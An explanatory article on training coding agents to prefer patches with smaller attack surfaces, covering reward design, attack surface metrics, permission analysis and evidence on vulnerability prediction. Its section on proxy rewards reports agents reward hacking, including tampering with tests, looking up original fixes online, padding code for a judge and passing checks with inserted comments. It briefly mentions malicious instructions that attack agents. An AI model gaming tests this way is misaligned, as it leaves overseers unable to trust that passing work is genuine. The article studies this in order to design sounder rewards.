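# Training Coding Agents to Prefer Smaller Attack Surfaces

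## What does it mean to train a coding agent towards a smaller attack surface?

A coding agent is a language model that reads a code base, edits files and runs commands over many steps to finish a software task. Claude Code and Codex are two widely used examples. The attack surface of a program is the set of points where an outsider can send data to it, take data from it or make it act. These points can include a web address that accepts uploads, an open network port or a file the program reads when it starts. Training an agent towards a smaller attack surface means changing the score it is trained to increase, so that when two solutions both work, the agent tends to produce the one that opens fewer of these points.

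The question matters more as agents write more of the code in use. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used a coding agent at work every day, and a report from Google that agents generate 75% of its new code. The paper adds that developers review these changes less and less. No published experiment appears to train an agent directly on a measure of attack surface. Researchers have trained models towards the related goals of making smaller edits and writing code that passes security tests, and most of what can be said about rewarding a smaller attack surface is inferred from those results.

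The attack surface here is that of the software agents write. Attacks on the agents themselves are a separate problem. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, 2026), for example, describes malicious instructions in outside material.

### How tests train an agent

An agent submits its work as a patch, or diff, which is the set of lines it adds, deletes or changes. Many tasks come from the history of real projects. In the benchmark *SWE-bench* (2023), the agent receives a bug report or request and the code as it stood before the project's developers dealt with it. According to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), an attempt succeeds when the patch applies and the associated tests pass. These include both tests that failed before the developers' fix and tests that already passed.

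The resolve rate is the share of repository tasks whose final patch passes the tests. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) reports resolve rates between 64.0% and 89.4% for 18 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks. For smaller exercises, such as repairing one function, researchers usually report Pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt.

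Both figures describe a model as a whole, but training needs a number for each attempt, called the reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes one way to compute it. An automated pipeline takes a merged change from GitHub, splits it into a fix patch and a test patch, and restores the project to its state before the fix. The tests must fail on the broken project and pass once the fix is applied. If they don't, the pipeline repairs the tests. An agent can then attempt the task many times, and each attempt earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

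Reinforcement learning uses these rewards to make the steps of successful attempts more probable. One common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. It scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. For attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, the score, or advantage, is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the whole group. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a bug, and they earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then raises the probability of every token (the word fragments a model writes) in the two passing attempts, and lowers it in the two failing ones.

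Suppose one of the passing patches changes 3 lines and the other changes 60. Both have an advantage of +1, so training reinforces them equally. The advantage doesn't depend on length or on whether the extra 57 lines open a port. Training could favor one patch over the other only if their rewards differed, for instance because the reward included a term for size.

The numbers are plausible. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave models a function with a one-line bug. The smallest repair changes only that line and passes all five of the task's tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, type conversion, handling of missing values and a resampling step. Its version passed the same five tests. Zhu and colleagues use the term "over-editing" for changing more code than the task requires.

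A related difficulty appears when all four attempts pass. Every reward then equals the mean, so the group carries no information about which attempt was better. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng et al., 2026) discards such groups during training for this reason. If the reward depends only on tests, the agent has fewer groups to learn from as it gets better at passing tests, although the passing patches may still differ a good deal in what they expose.

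### Surface, complexity and size of change

"Small", "simple" and "hard to attack" are separate properties, and a change that improves one can worsen another.

NIST, the US standards agency, defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, have an effect or extract data. Formal metrics also give some of these points more weight than others.

Complexity concerns the code inside that boundary. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a piece of code. A function with no branches scores 1, and each simple "if" adds 1. SonarSource, which introduced cognitive complexity, considers cyclomatic complexity a good measure of how testable code is but a poor measure of how maintainable it is. Cognitive complexity adds a penalty for nesting. Three "if" statements in sequence score 3, while the same three nested score 6, though both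 versions have a cyclomatic complexity of 4.

The size of a change is a property of the patch. Researchers measure it in lines or in edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the old code into the new. Once a project has merged the patch, its size no longer affects the running program, but the program's attack surface and complexity remain.

A small web service can show how the three come apart.

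- **A smaller change with a larger surface.** The service accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. A developer wants a colleague's machine to reach it as well. A patch of a dozen lines could admit that one machine. A patch of one line tells the service to listen on every network interface, and exposes it to anyone who can reach the computer.
- **A smaller surface with more complexity.** The service has a diagnostic page that anybody can open. Wrapping the page in a condition, so that it exists only on developers' machines, adds a branch to the code and removes an entry point from the public version.
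- **Less complexity with a larger change.** A function contains three nested "if" statements and a wrong comparison. Correcting the comparison takes one line. Rewriting the function so that it returns early in each case touches nearly every line and brings cognitive complexity down from 6 to 3. The surface stays as it was.

None of the three quantities counts vulnerabilities, the flaws that let someone break a system's security policy. As Manadhata and Wing (2011) note in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, a system can have a large attack surface and few vulnerabilities. An earlier paper by Howard, Pincus and Wing, *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, had proposed counting opportunities for attack instead of bugs. Manadhata and Wing take a larger surface to indicate that an attacker is likely to exploit whatever flaws exist with less effort and do more damage.

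### The case for the idea, and the main doubt

Manadhata and Wing argue for shrinking the attack surface because software ships with flaws. Improving the code reduces the number of flaws, while shrinking the surface limits what an attacker can do with those that remain, including any that nobody has found yet. This seems a reasonable fit for agents, which produce code faster than people can inspect it.

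A second reason is that smaller changes are easier to review, though this concerns the size of a change more than its attack surface. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers favoured small, focused changes and took longer over large ones, and in which the size of a change predicted defects. They also cite a study in which project maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the agent patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. But length is a crude measure of waste. On SWE-bench Verified, Goel and colleagues found that tests made up 61% of agents' extra edits and documentation another 13%, and a reviewer may welcome both.

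There is also good evidence that ordinary tests largely fail to check security. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions describe what the software should do and never mention security. Hidden tests check whether the finished program works and whether it is secure, testing security by running an attack against it. Six frontier agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both functional and secure on only 25.1% of tasks.

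Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the whole explanation. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code just after writing it, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Training could therefore help, since a reward could encourage agents to apply this knowledge while they work on the task.

It is less clear how far this supports a reward for smaller *surface* in particular. Wu and colleagues give the example of a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially made archive write files outside the importer's own directory. Because the importer has to accept archives, a count of entry points would be the same for the safe and unsafe versions, and the safe one may well need an extra check that makes it longer and slightly more complex. A surface reward could discourage an agent from adding a second importer that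 nobody asked for, but it would do little to make the first one safe.

The main doubt is whether any such measure stays reliable once agents are trained on it. A measure of attack surface is a proxy, something people can calculate and use in place of what they want. The Qwen Team argues that every automatic check on a coding agent is a proxy for human intent, and that optimisation widens the gap between the two. An agent that raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage is reward hacking. In the team's training runs, agents looked up the original fix online or tampered with the tests. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, 28.57% of attempts from a model trained without monitoring both passed the tests and triggered a detector for such behaviour. Penalising the behaviour during training cut that figure to 0.56%, and the share of attempts that passed without triggering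 the detector rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. So training can reduce reward hacking, at least where the designers know which shortcuts to look for.

Measures based on a program's text may be especially easy to game. The Qwen Team found that when a judge scored web pages from source code and screenshots, models learned to write ever longer code to raise their scores. This did not happen with a judge that operated the pages in a browser. Static analysers, which look for flaws in code without running it, are an obvious source of security rewards that are easy to compute, but Wu and colleagues object that they match patterns and miss behaviour. The same group rewrote the security tests it had taken from an existing collection, because many inspected source text and a solution could sometimes pass them by including particular comments.

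An agent can also maximize a security score by writing code that does almost nothing. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) adds a reward term that discourages large changes in code length, partly because empty code would always count as safe. The problem is more direct for attack surface, since a program that accepts no input has almost none. Requiring the functional tests to pass rules out the empty program, but the agent could still remove a feature that users rely on if the tests don't cover it.

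### Using a metric as a reward or as an evaluation

The same formula can serve as an evaluation or as a reward, but it must meet a much higher standard as a reward. An evaluation only measures a finished model, whereas training on a reward changes the model over many rounds, in whatever direction raises the score.

Zhu and colleagues used edit size both to evaluate models and to train them. They first compared frontier models on excess edit distance, which is how much more a repair changes than the smallest known repair does. To check the measure, they had three experienced developers compare 100 pairs of working repairs. In 94.8% of the pairs on which the developers reached a decision, the repair with the smaller distance was the one the majority found easier to review. They then trained models to edit less. The developers' judgments strongly support using the distance for evaluation, but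 do not by themselves establish that people's judgments would still match the measure after a model had been trained to lower it.

The Qwen Team's three criteria for a training signal help explain how training differs from evaluation. A signal should be practical to compute at scale, faithful to what people want, and robust when a model optimises against it. An evaluation can manage with faithfulness alone. For example, a benchmark can use a map of a program's attack surface that took an expert a day to make, but that method is too slow for a training run that has to score thousands of attempts.

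For the same reason, a reward has to be tested with something other than the reward itself. Wang and colleagues gave an attempt 0.5 for working code and 1 for code that was both working and secure. They tested the trained agents on two benchmarks outside the training set, after removing the overlapping tasks they found. A reward for a smaller attack surface would need at least this much testing, and preferably also security tests that attack the running program, because a lower surface score after training on that score shows only that the optimisation worked.

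Starting with evaluation is less risky than starting with training. Goel and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report how much of an agent's code the task needed, alongside the resolve rate. Benchmarks could report attack surface in the same way without changing how agents are trained. If the measure turned out to be poor, the rankings would be misleading, but they would be easier to correct than a model trained on the same measure.

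## How is an attack surface measured?

Attempts to measure attack surface began with Windows. In 2003 Michael Howard, who worked on security at Microsoft, listed 17 features that gave attackers a likely way in, such as open network sockets, enabled guest accounts and folders that anybody could change. He counted how many of each a running copy of Windows had, weighted the counts and added them up to get what he called the Relative Attack Surface Quotient.

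### Howard's quotient

Howard and colleagues extended the list to 20 by adding three scripting features, and wrote the calculation as a sum:

quotient = Σₜ Σᵢ *w*(*t*ᵢ)

Here *t* is a type of feature, *i* numbers the instances of that type on the machine, and *w* is the weight of each instance. An open socket has a weight of 1.0. A named pipe, which lets programs exchange data, has a weight of 0.8 because attackers generally can't reach one over the internet. A service has a weight of 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights, for a total of 2.1 if both apply.

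Applying Microsoft's security checklists lowered the quotient from 598.3 to 395.4 on Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server installed, and from 342.2 to 305.1 on Windows 2000. The checklists tell administrators to disable services and remove unnecessary accounts, both of which the quotient counts, so some decrease was inevitable. Howard and colleagues present the result as a sanity check.

Howard and colleagues acknowledge that a single total adds together things with different units. Ten open sockets and ten active web server components each add 10, though the risks may be quite different. The total also ignores combinations of features. A socket opened by a service with administrator rights counts the same as one opened by an ordinary service, although it is more attractive to an attacker. They therefore recommend looking at the count for each type of feature, and comparing only versions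 or configurations of the same system. Using the quotient to rank Windows against Linux would be "a big mistake", because the relevant features and the likely attackers differ.

### Damage potential and attacker effort

Manadhata and Wing's 2011 model starts by dividing the ways data crosses a system's boundary into methods, channels and data items. It does not depend on a list of Windows features.

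A method is a piece of code that other code can call. It is an entry point if data enters the system through it, and an exit point if data leaves through it. These points are direct when the method itself exchanges data with the outside, and indirect when it does so through other methods. Channels are the connections an attacker can use to reach the system, such as a network socket. Data items are stored data, such as files, cookies and database records, through which an attacker and the system can exchange data at different times. For instance, a user may save a comment today that the program reads tomorrow. Each of these resources belongs to the attack surface only if an attacker can use it to cause damage.

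Each resource then contributes according to a ratio:

contribution = damage potential / effort

*Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Tamimi and Lee, 2018) summarises how Manadhata and Wing estimate damage potential and effort. The damage potential of a method depends on its privileges, since an attacker who takes over code running as administrator can do more harm. The damage potential of a channel or data item depends on its type. Effort depends on the access rights an attacker must obtain before using the resource. For example, a page that anyone can open takes less effort to attack than one that requires an account.

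Adding up the contributions within each group gives a score in three parts:

surface = (Σ methods, Σ channels, Σ data items)

This score avoids Howard's problem of adding unlike units because it keeps the totals separate. It can compare two versions of a program, or two programs that do the same job, as long as the weights and the assumed attackers are the same. If one version scores at least as high on all three parts and higher on at least one, it has the larger surface. If it scores higher on methods and lower on channels, the metric can't rank the two overall until somebody decides how much a channel matters relative to a method. The scores are not probabilities, so a methods score of 20 doesn't mean a successful attack is twice as likely as with a score of 10.

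### An illustrative calculation

The application and the weights in this example are invented. A small web application stores notes for its users. Ordinary code has a damage potential of 3, and code with administrator privileges has a damage potential of 5. Effort is 1 for anything open to everyone and 3 for anything that requires a login. For simplicity, each endpoint (a web address that the program answers) counts as one method, even if data passes through it in both directions.

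| Endpoint | Damage potential | Effort | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login page | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Public search | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| View notes | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Edit notes | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total for methods** | | | **8** |

The application has one network port, which contributes 1 to the channels total, and one store of notes, which contributes 1 to the data total. Its score is (8, 1, 1).

Users now want to download their notes as a PDF. One patch adds a download endpoint behind the existing login and runs it with ordinary privileges. This endpoint contributes 3/3 = 1, so the score becomes (9, 1, 1). Another patch instead adds an endpoint that anyone can open and runs it with administrator privileges. This endpoint contributes 5/1 = 5, so the score becomes (13, 1, 1).

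A test that requests a PDF and checks its contents could pass with either patch. Counting endpoints would not distinguish the patches, and neither would Howard's quotient, which gives a dynamic web page 0.6 regardless of who can open it. The ratio does distinguish them, and any sensible change of weights would leave their order the same, because the open endpoint is worse on both privileges and access.

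Other comparisons depend on the weights or have no definite result. An open endpoint with ordinary privileges contributes 3, while one with administrator privileges behind a login contributes 5/3, or about 1.7. If the weight for administrator privileges were 10 instead of 5, the login-protected endpoint would contribute about 3.3, more than the open one. A patch that removed the public search and opened a second port might give (5, 2, 1), which is neither larger nor smaller than the original (8, 1, 1) because the first number falls and the second rises.

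### Following data through the code

A score based on direct entry points leaves out the code that handles input after it enters the program. In the notes application, the download endpoint might pass a user's text through several other functions before producing a PDF, and a flaw in any of them could matter. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (Theisen, Herzig and colleagues, 2015) reports that Manadhata and Wing used a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, to find direct entry points but left indirect ones for future work. It also reports that their method needed expert judgment and manual effort.

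Reachability analysis follows the call graph inwards from the entry points to find the functions that outside data might reach. *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces* (Moshtari, Okutan and Mirakhorli, 2021) describes metrics by Munaiah and Meneely that measure how close each function is to an entry point, an exit point or a dangerous system call. Such metrics could detect a patch that adds no endpoint but connects an existing one to code that runs operating system commands. However, a call graph shows only that one function can call another, not whether an attacker's data arrives intact or a check stops it on the way.

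Theisen and colleagues instead used crashes to identify the attack surface. When a program crashes, the system can save a stack trace, which lists the chain of function calls that led to the crash. If a user's activity caused the crash, the listed functions must be on a path that users can reach. The researchers collected traces from Windows 8 crashes, both on customers' machines and during Microsoft's own fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it random or malformed input. They discarded hardware failures and matched the remaining traces to the code. When a function name could belong to several source files, they included all of those files.

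The resulting surface contained 48.4% of the Windows binaries (compiled program files) and 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. A security team that reviewed only these binaries would have missed about one known vulnerability in twenty. Fuzzing may have uncovered some of those vulnerabilities, which would inflate the 94.6% figure. *Risk-based attack surface approximation* (Theisen, Murphy and Williams, 2017) later explored the technique with crashes from Firefox as well as Windows. The technique suits large, established products. Code joins the approximated surface only after it has been involved in a crash, and a patch that an agent has just written has no crash history.

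Some later metrics also give credit for defences. For a running process, Tamimi and Lee calculate exposure as

exposure = *M* / (1 + *p*)

where *M* is the number of methods and *p* is how many of five protections are present. One of these protections, for example, randomises where a process sits in memory. A process with 40 methods has an exposure of 40 with no protections and about 6.7 with all five. Tamimi and Lee multiply exposure by impact, which in their power grid example can be the amount of electricity supply an attacker could cut off. This formula can fall without the loss of a single entry point, so it measures something broader than the set of ways in.

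### Disagreement about what belongs to the surface

The metrics differ partly because people mean different things by the term. *Attack Surface Definitions*, a literature review by Theisen, Munaiah and Williams, found that 71% of papers neither defined "attack surface" nor cited a definition. The definitions it did find variously described paths through a system, lists of features, actions by outsiders or exposed vulnerabilities. The review recommends that researchers adopt Howard's dimensions of targets, channels and access rights, and state which quantities they use to measure them.

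Whether a patch counts as an improvement can depend on the definition used. Suppose a developer adds a login check to an open page. NIST's definition concerns points on the system's boundary, so a simple count stays the same because the page is still there. Under Manadhata and Wing's metric, the score falls because the attacker's effort rises. *CRV2 ReducingAttSurf*, an archived draft from the security foundation OWASP, includes authentication code in the surface, so a crude count of surface code would go up. Only the effort-based score would show the login check as a security improvement, which is how most people would regard it.

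Moshtari and colleagues tried to determine from evidence what an attack surface contains. They examined 810 reports of actual vulnerabilities and 634 entries from a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and asked where each attack entered, what it targeted and what mechanism made it possible. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers label pieces of text and build categories from the labels. The three researchers met weekly for a year to compare and merge their labels.

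Their final list contains 254 components that they did not find in earlier attack surface research. Earlier work covered only 8 of their 119 source-code concepts, or 6.7%. The additions include inputs that a count of web addresses would miss, such as environment variables, certificates and HTTP headers (extra fields sent with a web request). A patch could make a program trust one of these inputs without adding an endpoint.

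The list is more useful as a checklist than as a formula. It has no weights, and the 6.7% depends on how finely the researchers divided their own concepts. It also includes mechanisms such as weak encryption and poor input validation, which Manadhata and Wing would class as flaws, not surface. A metric that counted flaws as well as surface would fall whenever a developer fixed a bug.

Even with an agreed definition, a smaller attack surface would not always be better. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016), in *A Survey on Security Metrics*, point out that uninstalling security software reduces the attack surface without necessarily improving security. They also discuss a variant that counts only the parts of the surface used in past attacks. This is useful for studying old incidents, but future attacks may use other parts. How well any of these scores predicts real vulnerabilities is a separate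 empirical question.

### Permissions

Permissions are easier to measure than most parts of the attack surface, because a tool can compare what a program is allowed to do with what its code appears to need. In Manadhata and Wing's terms, permissions affect damage potential, because they limit what an attacker can do after taking over a piece of code but don't usually create a new way in.

*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) measured excess permissions in 789 open-source serverless applications on Amazon's cloud. Serverless applications consist of small functions that the cloud provider runs on demand. Each function has a policy that lists the actions it may perform on other services, such as reading a file or deleting a database record. Developers can name individual actions or use a wildcard, which may grant every action a service offers.

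The PrivLess tool derives a smaller policy from the source code. It needs a table that links each call in Amazon's programming library to the permissions that call requires. No provider publishes a complete table, so PrivLess builds one by combining evidence from six kinds of source, including official permission lists and the names of the calls, and gives more weight to the more reliable sources.

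A static analyser finds the code each function can call and extracts every request that code makes to a cloud service. PrivLess uses each request's parameters to look up the permissions it needs. For example, reading a specified version of a stored file needs a different permission from reading the file without specifying a version.

The tool corrects this list against the developer's own policy. It drops any inferred permission that the developer never granted, on the assumption that the application already works. It also allows for needs that the code doesn't show, such as writing to a log. PrivLess keeps a granted permission it can't explain only if the function uses the service in question, no other function in the application visibly needs that permission, and the permission fits the kind of access observed. For example, a function that only reads data can't keep a permission to write.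 The excess is *G* \ *R*, the permissions in the granted set *G* that are not in *R*, the set that remains after these steps.

One application in the study managed task lists. Its five functions shared a policy that gave each of them six database permissions, or 30 grants in all. Each function needed only one permission, so 25 of the 30 grants were unnecessary. For example, the function that listed tasks could also delete them.

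Developers had granted 538,390 permissions across all the applications, but PrivLess identified only 1,896 as necessary. By that count, 99.65% of the permissions were unnecessary, though wildcards account for most of the excess. The 184 applications that used wildcards held about 98% of all the permissions granted. In the other 605, the possible reduction was still 61.78%. Twelve applications had permissions that could help an attacker avoid detection, for instance by switching off logging, and none of the twelve needed them.

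The exact averages are uncertain because the paper's introduction reports 418.75 permissions granted per application and 1.55 required, while its evaluation reports 683.37 and 2.40. The sample also includes only public projects that use one deployment framework. Neither problem seems large enough to overturn the main finding.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta also tested whether programs still work under the smaller policies. One of their five applications failed to deploy. On a local imitation of Amazon's cloud, 29 of 31 functions behaved as before, and on the real service 21 of 31 did. They attribute only one failure to PrivLess, which had missed a call made through third-party code, and most of the rest to deployment or environment problems. PrivLess can also miss web requests that bypass Amazon's library.

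PrivLess counts a permission as necessary if the code needs it. This works well when a developer has written a reasonable program but a careless policy. A coding agent, however, may write both the program and the policy. If it adds an unrequested function that deletes old records, PrivLess will count permission to delete as necessary.

### Measuring a single patch

Howard and colleagues imagined a dial on a developer's screen that would show whether the latest change had enlarged or reduced the attack surface. The equivalent for a coding agent is to measure the attack surface the same way before and after its patch and take the difference. Parts of this are easy to automate.

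| Measure | What a tool can find | Main cost | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry points | New or removed endpoints, commands and ports | Rules for each web framework, and perhaps a run of the program | Who counts as an outsider |
| Damage and effort | The change in each of the three totals | Little, once the entry points and weights are known | Weights for privileges and access rights |
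| Reachability | Functions that outside data may newly reach | A call graph of the whole project | Which functions are dangerous |
| Permissions | Grants that the code doesn't appear to use | Static analysis of the whole application | Whether the task called for that code |

Tools that inspect a running system measure only part of its attack surface. Theisen and colleagues describe Microsoft's Attack Surface Analyzer as detecting changes in configuration but not in code. It could detect a newly opened port but would probably miss a new endpoint behind a port that was already open.

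Deeper analysis takes time. Yeboah-Duako and Datta report that PrivLess took 193.6 seconds per application on average, and about eight minutes or more for the slowest 5%. At the average speed, analysing eight training attempts at one task would take about 26 minutes of machine time, although the analyses could run in parallel. PrivLess spent nearly all its time running CodeQL, a static analyser, and the researchers suggest that a simpler analyser could be faster but less precise.

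Measuring an attack surface requires human judgment mainly to set the weights and draw the trust boundary, which separates the parts of a system that its owners trust from everything else. If the notes application sits on a company's internal network, somebody has to decide whether employees count as potential attackers. A tool can't determine this from the patch, and the answer changes the effort assigned to every endpoint. Howard and colleagues deliberately left their general formula open because analysts may want to measure different things in different systems.

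The people who run a single product could set the boundary and weights once and reuse them for every patch. Coding agents usually train on tasks from many unrelated projects, so the designers of the training would have to set a boundary and weights for each project or apply one generic set to all of them. A generic set would sometimes rank two patches in the wrong order.

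## How well do attack surface and complexity metrics predict real vulnerabilities?

To check whether a score ranks two patches in the right order, researchers have to compare it with real vulnerabilities. They have done this for several large programs, but most studied complexity, size and change history, and only a few studied attack surface.

In these studies, researchers usually calculate metrics for every file in a program, collect the program's reported vulnerabilities, and label a file vulnerable if developers changed it to fix one. They label all other files neutral, even though some probably contain undiscovered flaws.

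The metrics identify riskier code, often much better than chance. But most of the code they flag has no known vulnerability, and much of their success seems to come from their correlation with code length. The studies also observe existing programs without changing them, so they don't test whether lowering a metric makes a program safer.

### Complexity, size and history

*Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (Shin, Meneely and colleagues, 2011) tested 28 metrics on Firefox and on the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. The metrics covered complexity, code churn (how often and how much developers had changed a file) and developer activity, such as the number of people who had worked on a file. Fewer than 1.4% of the files in either project were vulnerable. For Firefox, the researchers trained statistical models on earlier releases and tested them on the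 next one, much as a security team would use them. They had only one release of the kernel, so they trained on nine tenths of its files and tested on the remaining tenth, rotating which tenth they held out.

In both projects, 24 of the 28 metrics differed between vulnerable and neutral files. Models that used all three types of metric found over 80% of the vulnerable files and wrongly flagged fewer than 25% of the neutral ones.

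Complexity metrics alone did worse. On the kernel, none of the 100 test runs using them reached the researchers' target of 70% recall with fewer than 25% false positives. On Firefox, more than half the runs did, but largely by selecting long files. A reviewer who followed the complexity model would have had to read 74% to 85% of the code. Compared with choosing files at random, this saved at most 7% of the reading, and for one release it required 3% more.

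Code churn and developer activity predicted vulnerabilities better, but they are of little use in a reward because an agent can't change how many people have worked on a file or how often they edited it last year.

*Searching for a Needle in a Haystack* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams, 2010) found only weak rank correlations between software metrics and the number of vulnerabilities in a Windows Vista binary. A rank correlation runs from −1 to +1 and is near 0 when two quantities are unrelated. The strongest was 0.292, for how often engineers had edited the binary. The correlation was 0.281 for total lines of code and 0.276 for total cyclomatic complexity.

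Their prediction models missed most of the vulnerable binaries. The best median recall was only about 0.2, although the best median precision was about two thirds, meaning that two out of three flagged binaries were vulnerable. Shin and colleagues' Firefox and kernel models had the opposite problem, finding most of the vulnerable files but with a precision below 5%. Part of the difference probably comes from training, because Shin and colleagues discarded neutral files until they had as many neutral files as vulnerable ones, which leads a model to flag more files.

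A study of Chrome shows why it is hard to say which metric matters. *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture Coupling and Software Vulnerabilities* (Lagerström, Baldwin and colleagues, 2017) examined 16,268 files, 290 of which developers had changed to fix vulnerabilities. Whether a file was vulnerable correlated at 0.18 with churn, 0.135 with lines of code and 0.11 with cyclomatic complexity. Correlations with such a rare outcome tend to be low even when a metric is useful, so these figures don't show that the metrics are worthless.

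The larger problem is that the metrics overlap. Lines of code had a correlation of about 0.80 with both complexity and churn, and Lagerström and colleagues could not include all three in one regression to separate their effects. This matters little to a security team that only wants a list of files to inspect, but it matters when designing a reward. An agent can make code less complex without making it shorter, and the benefit may come entirely from shorter code.

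*LEOPARD* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared a more elaborate metric directly with length. The tool it describes, also called LEOPARD, works on individual functions in C and C++. It first adds up a function's cyclomatic complexity and three measures of its loops, and groups functions with the same total. Within each group, it ranks functions by a second score, which counts features that often accompany memory errors and missing checks, such as pointer operations and nested conditions. It then takes the highest-ranked functions from every group. A single ranking of all functions would have missed simple functions that were vulnerable.

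The researchers tested LEOPARD on 11 open-source projects with 600,825 functions, 698 of them vulnerable. Flagging 20% of each project's functions with LEOPARD covered 74.0% of the vulnerable ones on average. Flagging the longest 20% achieved most of that, covering 63.7%, though LEOPARD's selection gave reviewers 13.8% less code to review. When the researchers flagged only 5%, length did better, covering 34.3% against LEOPARD's 29.2%.

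Both methods did far better than two popular static analysers, each of which flagged at most 10% of the vulnerable functions in any project. Even a weak metric can therefore be more useful for finding suspicious code than a tool that looks for specific mistakes.

General code quality is not a good substitute for these metrics either. *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?* (Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan, 2015) linked 374,686 Chromium bug tracker entries and 703 vulnerabilities to the files that developers had changed. Files with more bugs before a release were only slightly more likely to need a security fix in the following year. Inspecting the 20 files with the most bugs per line would have covered at most 1.4% of the vulnerabilities, while the best possible choice of 20 files would have covered 12% on average. None of the 20 files with the most vulnerabilities per line were among the 20 with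 the most bugs per line.

Earlier security bugs and, in most releases, work on new features were better indicators of vulnerabilities. The modest link with new features fits the idea that extra functionality brings extra risk. The weak link between ordinary bugs and vulnerabilities suggests that an agent that gets better at passing functional tests won't necessarily write much safer code.

### Why most warnings are false

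A metric can separate vulnerable files from other files well on average and still give mostly false alarms, because vulnerable files are rare. In *Can Fault Prediction Models and Metrics be Used for Vulnerability Prediction?*, Shin and Williams (2010) trained a model to predict ordinary faults in Firefox 2.0 from complexity, churn and past faults, then checked how well it predicted vulnerabilities. Of the 11,051 files, 363 (about 3%) were vulnerable. The model found 92% of them, but only 9% of the files it flagged were vulnerable.

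With the figures rounded, a program of 10,000 files would look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| No known vulnerability | 2,730 | 6,970 | 9,700 |
| **Total** | **3,000** | **7,000** | **10,000** |

The model is informative, since a file it flags has a 9% chance of being vulnerable, compared with about 0.4% for a file it doesn't flag. Even so, 2,730 of its 3,000 warnings are false.

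The general relationship is

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *r* is recall, *f* is the share of neutral files that the model flags, and *b* is the base rate, the share of all files that are vulnerable. Here *r* is 0.9, *f* is about 0.28 and *b* is 0.03, which gives a precision of 0.09. If 20% of files were vulnerable and the model worked equally well, precision would rise to about 44%. Shin and Williams measured something close to this. Ordinary faults affected 20% of the Firefox files, and the same model predicted those with a precision of 47%. When the researchers relabelled most of the faulty files as neutral, so that faults became as rare as vulnerabilities, precision fell sharply.

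False positives are a bigger problem when metrics flag smaller pieces of code, such as functions. Du and colleagues studied the Linux kernel, where 256 of 488,960 functions were known to be vulnerable. Flagging 20% of the functions covered 59.6% of the vulnerable ones, or about one vulnerable function in every 640 flagged.

Some false alarms may be real flaws that nobody had reported. Du and colleagues found eight new vulnerabilities by using LEOPARD's results to direct manual review and fuzzing. True precision is therefore higher than measured precision, though probably not by enough to change the conclusion for the kernel.

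A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time. Shin and colleagues calculate that one engineer who spent a day on each file flagged in a single Firefox release would need over seven years. In training, a false alarm lowers the reward for harmless code. These errors are systematic, so they would not average out over many attempts. Harmless code with many branches would receive the same penalty every time, and the agent would learn to avoid branches whether or not they affected security.

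The base rate of insecure solutions also depends on the tasks. They are common on a benchmark of past vulnerabilities, such as the one by Wu and colleagues, and much rarer on ordinary maintenance tasks, so a warning is more likely to be right on the benchmark.

### Evidence on attack surface itself

The strongest result for attack surface comes from crash traces that Theisen and colleagues collected from Windows 8. Their figures imply that the average binary on the attack surface had about 19 times as many known vulnerabilities as the average binary outside it.

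Knowing which code was on the attack surface helped less with finding the flaws in that code. Theisen and colleagues ran prediction models on the whole system and then only on code that appeared in crashes, their proxy for the attack surface. Recall rose from 7% to 10% for binaries and from 2% to 5% for source files. Precision stayed at 50% for binaries and rose from 50% to 69% for source files. A designer might reasonably conclude that moving code onto the surface is worth noticing, but that the surface alone is little help in judging which of two exposed components is safer.

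The concentration of vulnerabilities may also partly reflect how hard people looked for them. Code that many people run has more chances to crash, and attackers and security researchers have more reason to study it.

Of the 66 Windows Vista vulnerabilities that Zimmermann and colleagues describe, attackers could exploit 46 remotely and 62 without logging in. This seems to support metrics that give more weight to open entry points. But the figures don't show how much of Vista's code was reachable without a login, so we can't tell whether that code was more likely to be flawed.

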